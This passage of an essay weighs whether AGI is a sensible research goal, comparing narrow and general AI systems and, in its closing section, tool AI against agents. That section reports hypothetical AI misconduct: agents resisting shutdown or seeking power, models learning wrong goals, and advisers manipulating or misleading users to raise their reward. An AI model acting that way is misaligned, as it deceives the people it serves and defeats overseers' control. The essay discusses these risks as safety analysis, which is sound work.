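A definition could avoid the contradiction by covering every possible task. Goldfeder and colleagues reject such a definition using the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, it states that all methods perform equally well when we average over all possible problems.

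A small example shows why. Suppose a program is given two yes-or-no answers and must predict the third. There are eight possible sequences of three answers. A program that always repeats the second answer is right in four of them, and a program that always predicts the opposite is right in the other four. No rule can do better, because whatever the first two answers are, "yes" comes next in one sequence and "no" in the other.

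This result requires all eight sequences to count equally. The table shows what happens if each answer instead has a 90% chance of being the same as the one before.

| Rule for the third answer | All sequences equally likely | Answers usually repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the second answer | 50% | 90% |
| Guess the opposite | 50% | 10% |
| Always guess "yes" | 50% | 50% |

When problems have a pattern, one rule can be much better than the others. Real problems have many patterns. Objects stay where people put them, words follow grammar, and similar patients tend to respond to similar drugs. The theorem's average also includes problems without a pattern, which are the overwhelming majority. There are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, and nearly all the ways of sorting them into two groups look like the results of coin tosses, so there is little reason to want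 a machine that can learn them.

The theorem therefore rules out a learner that beats all others at everything, but few people who want AGI are asking for one. Most definitions require a system that matches people at things people can do, which the theorem can't rule out because people already do them.

### Do broad systems spread themselves too thin?

Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument is about resources, although they present it as a restatement of the theorem. A system that divides a fixed budget E equally among n tasks can use only E/n on each, which approaches zero as n grows. A specialist can use the whole budget on one task and should therefore do it better.

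That would follow if learning one task never helped with another. Suppose instead that each task takes 100 units of computing to learn from scratch, and that 90 of those units go on things that all the tasks require, such as understanding English. Twenty separate specialists would need

20 × 100 = 2,000 units

A single system that learned the shared part only once would need

90 + 20 × 10 = 290 units

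Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, but warn that it can also do harm, because tasks may compete for space in the same network or pull its settings in different directions. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks. Researchers have to find out by experiment, because they can't work it out from the theorem or by dividing E by n.

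They also point out that some large models send each query to a specialised part of the network, and they count this as a success for specialisation. It may well be one for engineers, but most people would call a single product general if it can do almost any job, however its parts divide the work.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. In their summary, SAI "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also fill in gaps where people are incapable. Their formal definition omits "important" and requires a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure SAI by how quickly it learns new tasks.

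The table compares the formal definition with some definitions of AGI.

| Goal | Tasks | Standard | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Most non-physical tasks | Median skilled adult | Performance |
| AGI (OpenAI) | Most economically valuable work | Better than people | Performance |
| AGI (ARC Prize) | Any skill a person can learn | As efficient as people | Learning |
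| SAI (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Any task people can do, and useful ones they can't | Better than people | Learning |

SAI is the most demanding goal in the table. A system that achieved it would presumably also meet the other three definitions, given time to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to the one by François Chollet, who created the ARC tests. They differ from him mainly in that they refuse to call such a system general and don't want to measure progress against people.

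Researchers pursuing SAI might still build something different from AGI. They could develop a method for producing a new specialist whenever somebody needs one, rather than one system that knows everything. An AI that predicts protein structures would then never have to do laundry. But anyone who owned such a method could quickly have a machine for any job, which is most of what people hope for or fear from AGI.

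SAI also has some of the faults that Goldfeder and colleagues find in AGI. They say that a good definition must be measurable, and criticise OpenAI's because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks. But measuring learning speed also requires choosing tasks. If one system learns law in a day and surgery in a month, and another does the reverse, we can't say which is more adaptable until we decide how much each skill matters. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to judge which tasks are useful.

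As a guide to research, the proposal is more distinctive. They favour world models, which predict the consequences of actions so that a system can plan, and oppose relying so heavily on language models that predict one word or part of a word at a time. They argue that such a model's errors build up. If each step has an independent chance e of going wrong, the chance that n steps are all correct is

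(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of making no mistakes is 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. The formula assumes that a model can never notice and repair a mistake. Programs that write code can find and fix mistakes by running the code and reading the error messages, and the long tasks that models have completed in METR's tests would be very hard to explain if models could not recover from mistakes. World models may still turn out to be better, but that dispute is about how to reach AGI, so a researcher could agree with LeCun and still have AGI as a goal.

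### What AI researchers prefer

Critics of the goal often cite the survey that accompanied AAAI's 2025 report. In it, 77% of respondents put "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", and 23% chose AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues quote this result. The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

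The 77% may be based on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If only 31% answered the AGI questions, the result would come from about 150 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven points, which is too small to cast doubt on the majority. But people who chose to answer questions about AGI may not be typical of the field.

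The wording is a bigger problem, because the two options aren't mutually exclusive. Someone who wants to build AGI can also insist on acceptable risks, and hardly anyone would admit to wanting unacceptable ones, so the question doesn't measure how many researchers think AGI is a bad goal. It would have been more informative to describe two projects with equally acceptable risks, one aimed at AGI and one at a specific problem, and ask which should get the money. According to The Decoder, 70% in the same survey opposed halting research until safety mechanisms existed, so the 77% can't all have wanted the work to stop.

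Salvaggio nevertheless suggests that most respondents would agree with him that AGI distracts from better goals. He also cites the 76% who thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But a respondent could doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still expect another method to produce it soon.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked a much larger group of researchers whether AGI is inevitable. 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. But only about 5% of those invited completed the survey, and it didn't define AGI, so the respondents who agreed may have had quite different machines in mind. Someone can also think AGI is inevitable without thinking it a sensible goal.

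### Does the term mainly serve its promoters?

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that such a vague goal survives because talk of machines with human-like minds benefits the companies selling AI. It makes their products seem more capable and their success more inevitable. Bender and Hanna call "AI" itself a marketing term. Sullivan (2025), a technology journalist, likewise writes that AI companies have used their "quest" for AGI to win investment, fascinate the press and charm policymakers.

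This is a good reason to be sceptical when a company raising money announces that AGI is near. It is weaker evidence against the goal itself. Drug companies profit from hopes of curing cancer, but a cure would still be worth having. And not everything companies say about AGI obviously helps them. AAAI's report notes that some people think companies emphasise extreme outcomes for their own benefit, but questions whether a company gains from the idea that its technology could end humanity.

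Some of AGI's promoters have since become less enthusiastic about the term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that it was "not a super useful term". Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that the idea may be out of date, and Nvidia's Huang has also played it down. If AGI were only a sales pitch, it would be odd for companies to drop it while money was still coming in, although they could be replacing it with a new pitch.

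The companies have changed what they build much less than what they call it. OpenAI and Anthropic still put most of their effort into models meant for almost any task, and both track how much of their own research those models can do. This is also a problem for Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who object both to the word's associations and to a few companies putting most of the field's computing power into one kind of system. Companies can keep doing that under any name.

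### The case for a distant aim

Defenders of AGI can say that a goal doesn't need a precise definition to organise research. The phrase "north-star goal" compares AGI to the North Star, which sailors steered by without expecting to reach it.

Some successful goals in technology were both ambitious and precise. Chip makers planned their research around Moore's law, which gave them a numerical target. AAAI's report credits robot football, where winning is clearly defined, with new theories of how teams of robots can learn and make decisions together. Both examples support Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' advice to be specific. Defenders of AGI therefore have to show that their vaguer goal achieved something that a precise one would not have.

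Large language models may be the best example of how aiming for AGI can help research. For years, separate programs for translating, summarising and answering questions outperformed any single model that did all three. People who wanted AGI had a reason to train one model on everything even while the results were worse, but those who wanted the best translation program had little reason to. The goal of AGI therefore favoured the approach that succeeded, though it is hard to prove that it made the difference, since a model with many uses also appeals to investors.

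Salvaggio answers the claim that AGI inspires ambitious science by pointing out that the world has plenty of other ambitious problems. He is right, but an AI researcher can't tell from a list of those problems which missing ability to work on. The goal of AGI offers a rough guide, because it directs attention to whatever people can do and machines can't. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on its Gemini models, told The Decoder that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. He now thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and to make real breakthroughs.

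Critics could fairly call this moving the goalposts. If the goal moves further away as people approach it, no one can ever show that they missed it. This does little harm to a researcher choosing the next problem, and the two abilities Vinyals says are missing are both more specific than "AGI" and worth working on. A moving goal matters much more in a contract, which is presumably why OpenAI and Microsoft specified a profit figure in theirs.

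## Do narrow systems or general ones make the more useful tools?

Someone who considers AGI a clear goal may still think that narrow systems would be more useful. Evidence can partly settle which are, because we can compare how well each kind of system does a given task, what it costs and how much checking its work needs. How much AI should do by itself is a separate question, because people can use a general model as a tool, and a narrow system such as a trading program can act without human approval.

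### The case for specialists

In *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for an essay prize, the author bets that 1,000 separate narrow networks would outperform a single AGI at any real business or military objective, given equal data and computing power. He or she expects the AGI to take longer to train, answer more slowly and need more checks, because people could ask it to do so many things.

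Running costs are the easiest part of this to work out. Suppose a company can either pay a fixed amount F to build a specialised model, which then costs c per use, or pay g per use for a general one. The specialist becomes cheaper after

F / (g − c) uses

If a specialized model costs $5,000 to build and test and 0.1 cents per use, and a general model costs 1 cent per use, the specialized model pays for itself after about 560,000 uses. A bank that sorts a million messages a month would reach that number in under three weeks, while a small law firm might never reach it.

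Narrow systems can also be cheaper to test, because a hospital can check a program that only reads chest X-rays by running it on thousands of old X-rays with known diagnoses.

Engineers can also build knowledge of a field into a narrow system. AlphaFold, for example, compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one often works only with a matching change at the other. These pairs give AlphaFold clues about the protein's shape before it makes a prediction.

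### General methods and general systems

A company that trains one general model pays only once for skills that many tasks share, such as understanding English. It can also serve customers whose tasks are too rare to justify training a specialized model.

History also seems to favour generality. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computing power had beaten the alternatives by a large margin. He thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building in human knowledge because they plan as if computing power were fixed, which would make this one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and within slightly more time than a typical project takes, a simpler method with far more computing power overtakes the one built on human knowledge. Chess programmers, for instance, spent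 years trying to encode what grandmasters know, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

But Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory supports general methods, not general systems. AlphaZero shows the difference more clearly, because Google DeepMind used a single learning method to master chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each game. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore accept Sutton's lesson while still wanting AI to specialise. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but think such a system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins.

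This reading of Sutton seems right. The history he describes is a good reason to doubt systems that depend on hand-written expertise, but it doesn't settle whether one model should do everything. Comparisons between actual systems are better evidence on that question.

### From Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the clearest case of a general model overtaking specialised ones. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems that attempted that year's Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and learned from the proofs that passed.

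Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, whereas the students had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of Google's general model had scored 35 points. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and it finished within the pupils' time limit.

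The general model clearly did better, but Google had partly specialized it with extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions to other problems and some tips on Olympiad questions. The specialist systems also relied partly on general models. AlphaProof included a language model, and Google had used Gemini to translate about a million practice problems for it. The problems also differed between the two years, and Google didn't publish how much computing power either attempt used.

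By late 2026 the problems had become much harder. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down, and the model found a case in which the speed grows without limit. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 copies of the model worked together for 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the writing alone would have cost $1.3 million, more than the prize.

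On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a version of the problem he understood, and that Claude then supplied key steps he could not yet fully explain.

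These results have reached different stages of checking. Lean's maintainers certified the Riemann proof within a day. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before it considers a prize.

Mathematicians also think the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't match its written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

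Even allowing for these doubts, 1,000 narrow networks look like a poor choice for mathematics. Research problems often need ideas from several areas, and nobody knows in advance which ones, so it is hard to decide what each network should specialise in.

### Proteins and weather

The leading systems for predicting the shapes of proteins, including the newest, are still specialized rather than general. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, presented IsoDDE. The company reports that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins in the cases least like its training data.

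Isomorphic also claims that IsoDDE has 2.3 times AlphaFold 3's success rate with antibodies, which attach to particular targets in the body, counting only very precise predictions. On a different antibody test, *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’* (Buntz, 2026) gives 76% for IsoDDE and 48% for AlphaFold 3, a ratio of about 1.6. Outsiders can't easily check either figure because Isomorphic keeps the system private.

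The other newcomer fits Goldfeder and colleagues' account of the bitter lesson. Biohub (2026), a research organisation that makes its models freely available, trained a language model on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Instead of sentences, the model processes chains of amino acids, and it learns to predict which amino acids evolution selects. Biohub then built a structure predictor, ESMFold2, on top of it. In Biohub's tests, ESMFold2 predicted how antibodies attach to their targets more successfully than AlphaFold 3, even without the comparison of related proteins that AlphaFold relies on. A general method had replaced some of the expert knowledge, but the resulting system works only on proteins.

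Biohub also tested its designs in the laboratory, after a computer search with ESMFold2 that took days. It designed small proteins to attach to five targets in cancer and immunology, and between 36% and 88% of them did, depending on the target. Designs based on antibodies worked 15% to 29% of the time.

Weather forecasting is similar, except that the specialized AI systems compete mainly with physics simulations. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) reported in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* that Google DeepMind's GenCast beat the leading physics-based forecast on 97% of 1,320 measures. GenCast produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that physics-based forecast, began running its own AI model alongside it in February 2025 and says the AI model uses about a thousandth as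 much energy per forecast. When someone asks a chatbot about tomorrow's weather, it looks up a forecast made by one of these two kinds of system.

Language models learn mostly from text, which may explain why these fields differ from mathematics. People write mathematics in words and symbols, so a general model is trained on a great deal of it. Protein structures and decades of air-pressure readings are mostly numbers in scientific databases, and a model trained on them doesn't need any training in English.

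### Language models for one profession

A language model built for bankers or doctors is harder to justify, because general models are also trained on text about banking and medicine. The financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on text that was about half financial documents, and in 2023 it beat three open general models on a set of financial tasks. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues published *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, in which GPT-4 easily beat BloombergGPT at answering questions about company reports. GPT-4 presumably cost much more to build, so the financial training may have helped BloombergGPT, but not enough to match it.

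*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven language models that developers had given extra medical training with the general models they started from. It made the comparison fairer by choosing the best instructions for each model separately. In half of the comparisons, the difference was not statistically significant. In the rest, the medical versions did worse more often than better.

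Specialisation worked well in *LoRA Land* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study from the AI company Predibase. The researchers took small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and tuned a separate copy for each of 31 tasks. The tuned copies did better than GPT-4 on most tasks, but GPT-4 did better on some broader ones, such as writing Python programs.

| Task | Specialised model | General model | Cost |
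|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company reports | BloombergGPT: 43% correct | GPT-4: 76% correct | BloombergGPT took 512 processors about 53 days to train; OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's cost |
| Medical questions | Better in 12% of comparisons | Better in 38% of comparisons | About equal to run, but the specialist needs extra training |
| 31 separate language tasks | Tuned small models: 10 points higher on average | GPT-4 | Predibase put the cost of tuning similar models at under $8 each |

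The small models had an advantage in Predibase's comparison because they had trained on examples of each task, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. But a company with many examples of its task has the same advantage. All three studies used models that are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to the best current systems. The contrast between the studies' results is more likely to last. Medicine is too broad for a little extra training to add much to what a general model already knows, but sorting one kind of message into fixed categories is narrow enough for a small model to learn almost completely.

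### General models that call specialists

Many systems now combine the two. A general model works out what the user wants, passes part of the job to a specialised program and uses the result.

The Riemann proof depended on such a combination. Alpöge's Lean code is about 17 million lines long, so no person could check it by reading. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes modern AI models as fuzzy and statistical, and Lean's checker as an older, completely literal kind of program. A model can suggest thousands of bad arguments without harm if the checker rejects them all.

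Once the checker has approved a proof, people only have to make sure that the code proves the right statement. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers did this. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics. The volunteers used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. They also ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages, since a bug in one was unlikely to appear in the others.

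In biology, language models call AlphaFold in much the same way. 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026) points out that details about individual atoms get lost when one system passes a structure to another, so the language model can't reason about them properly. SimpleX, a Chinese start-up, has tried to avoid this problem with Tetra-1, which handles text and protein structures within a single chain of reasoning. SimpleX claims that Tetra-1 outperforms AlphaFold 3, IsoDDE and Claude Opus 5.5 on hard cases. Independent researchers would need to confirm this, but if they do, the best specialist protein model will also be a language model.

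Goldfeder and colleagues also favour combining specialists, as long as engineers design how they work together. Supporters of AGI could describe the same product as a general system with good tools. If a trustworthy proof needed both Claude to find it and Lean to check it, it makes little sense to ask which was more useful. A company can still ask which part to improve. For proteins that may be the specialist, while for mathematics it has recently been the general model.

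### Correct answers that nobody understands

A system can beat every rival on a test and still not give people what they wanted from it. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Mathematicians had hoped that solving the problem would bring new ways of analysing fluids, which might lead to better models of turbulence, but knowing that the equations can break down doesn't by itself provide such methods or models.

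OpenAI also claims to have solved half of another Clay problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The five physicists who accepted the proof said they didn't claim to fully understand it. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone but said it was unlikely to change how physicists work.

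Many published results assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so a correct proof would be useful to the mathematicians who published them even if nobody could follow it yet. But a mathematician might reasonably prefer a weaker system that explained its ideas over a stronger one that produced 17 million lines of code.

Narrow systems can also score well on benchmarks before anyone has shown that they are useful. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that no one had yet tested any of the company's molecules in people, so there was no evidence about whether they were safe or effective. There is more evidence that AlphaFold is useful, since over three million researchers have used its database.

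### Replacing workers or helping them

Economists also worry that a machine can be useful to its owner at the expense of the people who used to do the work. Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) calls this danger "the Turing Trap", after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a person. The closer a machine comes to imitating people, the more easily an employer can use it to replace them. Workers then lose wages and the bargaining power they need to insist on a share of the gains. Machines that do what people can't are more likely to make workers valuable.

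Brynjolfsson also thinks that imitation is a modest ambition. He imagines that the ancient Greeks had automated all the work of their day. They would have had pottery and tunics without effort, but no vaccines or aircraft. Most of the improvement in living standards since then came from doing new things.

Whether a system is narrow or general doesn't determine whether it replaces workers or helps them. Automatic telephone switchboards were very narrow systems, and they replaced operators. General models can help workers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received suggestions from an assistant based on one of OpenAI's general models. The assistant increased the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, apparently because the assistant had learned the habits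 of the best agents. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

In *Can we have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that AI could help many more workers take on harder work, for example by giving nurses or electricians expert advice. They don't expect market forces alone to produce this kind of AI, partly because the US tax system favours machines. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and taxes add 25%, so the employer pays $37.50. A machine that does the same work for $35 an hour saves the employer $2.50, although it costs $5 more than the worker's wage. The three economists want governments to tax labour and machines more equally, fund research into AI that supports workers and give workers a say in how employers use it.

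One reply is that firms will buy whatever lowers their costs, regardless of what researchers intended. An assistant that makes an agent 15% faster cuts the labour cost of each solved problem by 13%. A later version that could do the whole job for half the wage would cut that cost by 50%, and most employers would probably choose it. On this view, changing research goals would achieve little unless prices changed too.

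Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson could accept most of this, since changing prices is one of their proposals. Research goals still have some influence, because firms can only buy products that somebody has developed. If the leading AI companies measure success by how much human work their models can do alone, employers will find more products that replace workers and fewer that assist them.

### Do China and the United States want different things?

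Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology researcher Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times in August 2025 that they worried Silicon Valley was so fixed on AGI that it was neglecting useful things it could do with existing AI. They wrote that China cared less about surpassing human intelligence and more about using the technology that already existed.

Government policy supports them. In the same month, China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan covers industry, science, consumer products and public services.

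Chinese companies fit the contrast less well. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, has described AGI as its goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. And some of the most useful specialised tools are American, including the protein models that Biohub, in California, gives away.

Applications are also often built on general AI, so the two aren't always alternatives. Many of the Chinese hospitals and local governments that rushed to adopt AI in early 2025 installed DeepSeek's general models. They could get a cheap tool that year because DeepSeek, a company aiming at AGI, had built one and let anyone download it.

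## Would building tools instead of AGI be safer, and could developers keep to it?

Many people who oppose AGI on safety grounds agree that it could be extremely useful, but they fear that people would lose control of it, perhaps permanently, and that everyone might die as a result. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that developers can avoid this danger and keep most of the benefits by building powerful tools instead.

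### Where three properties meet

Aguirre reads the letters A-G-I as three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (a broad range of abilities) and intelligence (skill at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He thinks the danger comes from combining them, so leaving out any one should make a system much easier to control.

Suppose a company tells an AI system to increase a factory's profits. Intelligence helps the system find plans that work. Generality lets those plans extend beyond the factory, for example to its suppliers or regulators. Autonomy lets the system carry them out before anyone checks them. The table shows what limits a system that lacks one or two of these properties.

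| Properties | Example | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Auction-bidding bot | It can only bid |
| Generality | Small language model | It does most things badly |
| Intelligence | AlphaGo | It only plays Go |
| Autonomy and intelligence | Driverless car | It only drives |
| Generality and intelligence | Chatbot that can only answer | People decide what to do with its answers |
| All three | AGI | Only the limits that developers manage to add |

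In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre warns that systems with two of the properties are riskier than systems with one and will take major effort to manage. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. A chainsaw can kill its owner, but unlike a tiger, it has no aims of its own.

AI agents might develop dangerous aims even if nobody intended them to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gains resources. It may therefore resist being switched off, or seek power, as a step towards a harmless goal. It may also learn the wrong goal in training, without anyone noticing until it meets a new situation. The paper suggests limits besides narrowness, such as restricting which actions an agent can take and how far ahead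 it can plan.

Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost", but he thinks people can wait until AGI is safe and still get the benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by ten years would mean about 60 million more deaths. Reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, about 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. The delay would therefore be worthwhile, even ignoring future generations, if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks that AGI is almost certainly safe, or that ten more years wouldn't make it safer, could reasonably reject the delay.

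### Google Maps as a model for AGI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in a critique of the Singularity Institute. The institute hoped to build an AGI agent with goals carefully designed to benefit humanity. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He imagined an AGI that worked the same way. Tools and agents would both begin by calculating which action does best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool would then display that action, its likely effects and some alternatives, whereas an agent would carry it out.

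Karnofsky thought that a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, because it has no instructions to maximise anything in the world. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting it and let people decide. He also thought that a tool AGI could help people work out how to build a safe agent, if they still wanted one.

This design is very easy to undo, because the two programs differ only in their last instruction. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator describes routinely writing a program that answers a question and then, once it does so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible.

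Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that "just make suggestions" sounds safe only because it leaves out the hard parts. An AGI asked for a cancer treatment would have to work out what the user wanted, predict the effects of its plans, search far more plans than it could check, and explain the best one. Programmers would also have to score its explanations. If they did so by how well things turned out, the system might tell users something false that led them to act as it preferred. If they allowed only plans that people could understand, they would lose many useful ones, since a biologist can't tell by reading a DNA sequence that its protein will cure cancer.

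Both men were partly right. The first widely used general AI systems were chatbots that answered questions, much as Karnofsky expected. But the Riemann proof shows that people can't always judge a tool's answer for themselves. Lean could check the proof, but nobody has a similar checker for an economic policy or a military plan.

### Why tools turn into agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't stick to tools, because agents are more useful and more capable. For example, customers would rather be driven to their destination than get good directions and have to drive themselves.

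Human review also slows a system down. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day and each takes a minute to review, that is nearly 17 hours of work. The company then has to hire more reviewers, check each action less carefully or let some through unchecked.

Human supervision can even make results worse. In chess contests that allowed computer help, people at first improved on the computer's choices. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human errors were increasingly deciding games, including clicking on the wrong move.

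On capability, Gwern argues that acting helps a system think. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to spend on a problem and which experiment to run next. It can also choose to just answer questions, as a tool does, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

This argument is weaker than the economic one as a reason to let AI act in the world. Gwern counts a network's choice of which part of an image to examine as an action, but that choice affects nothing outside the computer. The agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, for example, gave mathematicians a proof. A developer could allow that kind of planning and still forbid actions outside the computer, provided the agents can't get out.

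### Many services instead of one agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the advantages of AGI agents were overrated. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed getting general ability from a large collection of "comprehensive AI services". Each service would do a limited job, and some would develop new services when people asked for them.

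His example is a translation service, which receives a text, returns a translation and stops. It might contain more knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry than any person has, and use it only to translate better. For a new drug, separate services could suggest molecules, predict their side effects and plan trials, and people would decide what to do at each stage. AI could still speed up its own development, but through the whole research process instead of one agent rewriting itself.

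Drexler also has an answer to Yudkowsky's worry about misleading advice. Suppose an AI adviser compares two treatments:

| Treatment | Cures among people who take it | People who follow the advice | Cures among people advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 95% | 57% |

A system that predicts what will happen if the patient takes each treatment ranks A first, while one rewarded for the number of cures that follow its advice ranks B first and can increase its reward by exaggerating B's benefits. Developers can therefore avoid rewarding manipulation by scoring a system on its predictions about each option instead of on the effects of its advice. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems that tell people what they like to hear.

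He thinks there is little pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. Traders and armies may hand over quick tactical decisions because slow ones lose. Strategic decisions matter more but are less urgent, and people can evaluate an AI's advice before making them.

So far the evidence is mixed. When OpenAI announced an automated research intern in September 2026, it said that people still set its research priorities, which fits Drexler's distinction. But the leading companies have mostly built general models that can act as agents in many fields, because one such model can serve many customers. Drexler expected AGI agents to offer no compelling value beyond what services could provide. He also acknowledged that such services could help criminals or help someone build a dangerous agent.

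### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio thinks developers may create agents without meaning to. Language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Companies then reward answers that people like, which can teach a model to influence its users. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it.

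Scientist AI has two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, which recommends the best action, Scientist AI doesn't have to recommend anything. Scientists could use it for research, and companies could use it to check what their agents propose to do. Bengio and colleagues also want it to help people more safely build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

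In July 2026 LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, announced a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the full argument, which begins with the data. If a blogger writes that a bank is safe, the system learns that a particular person made this claim on a particular date, not that the claim is true. It has to explain why the person made the claim, and lying is one possible explanation. The system treats only direct measurements, completed calculations and proven statements as facts.

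The predictor then learns to estimate

P(y | x, D)

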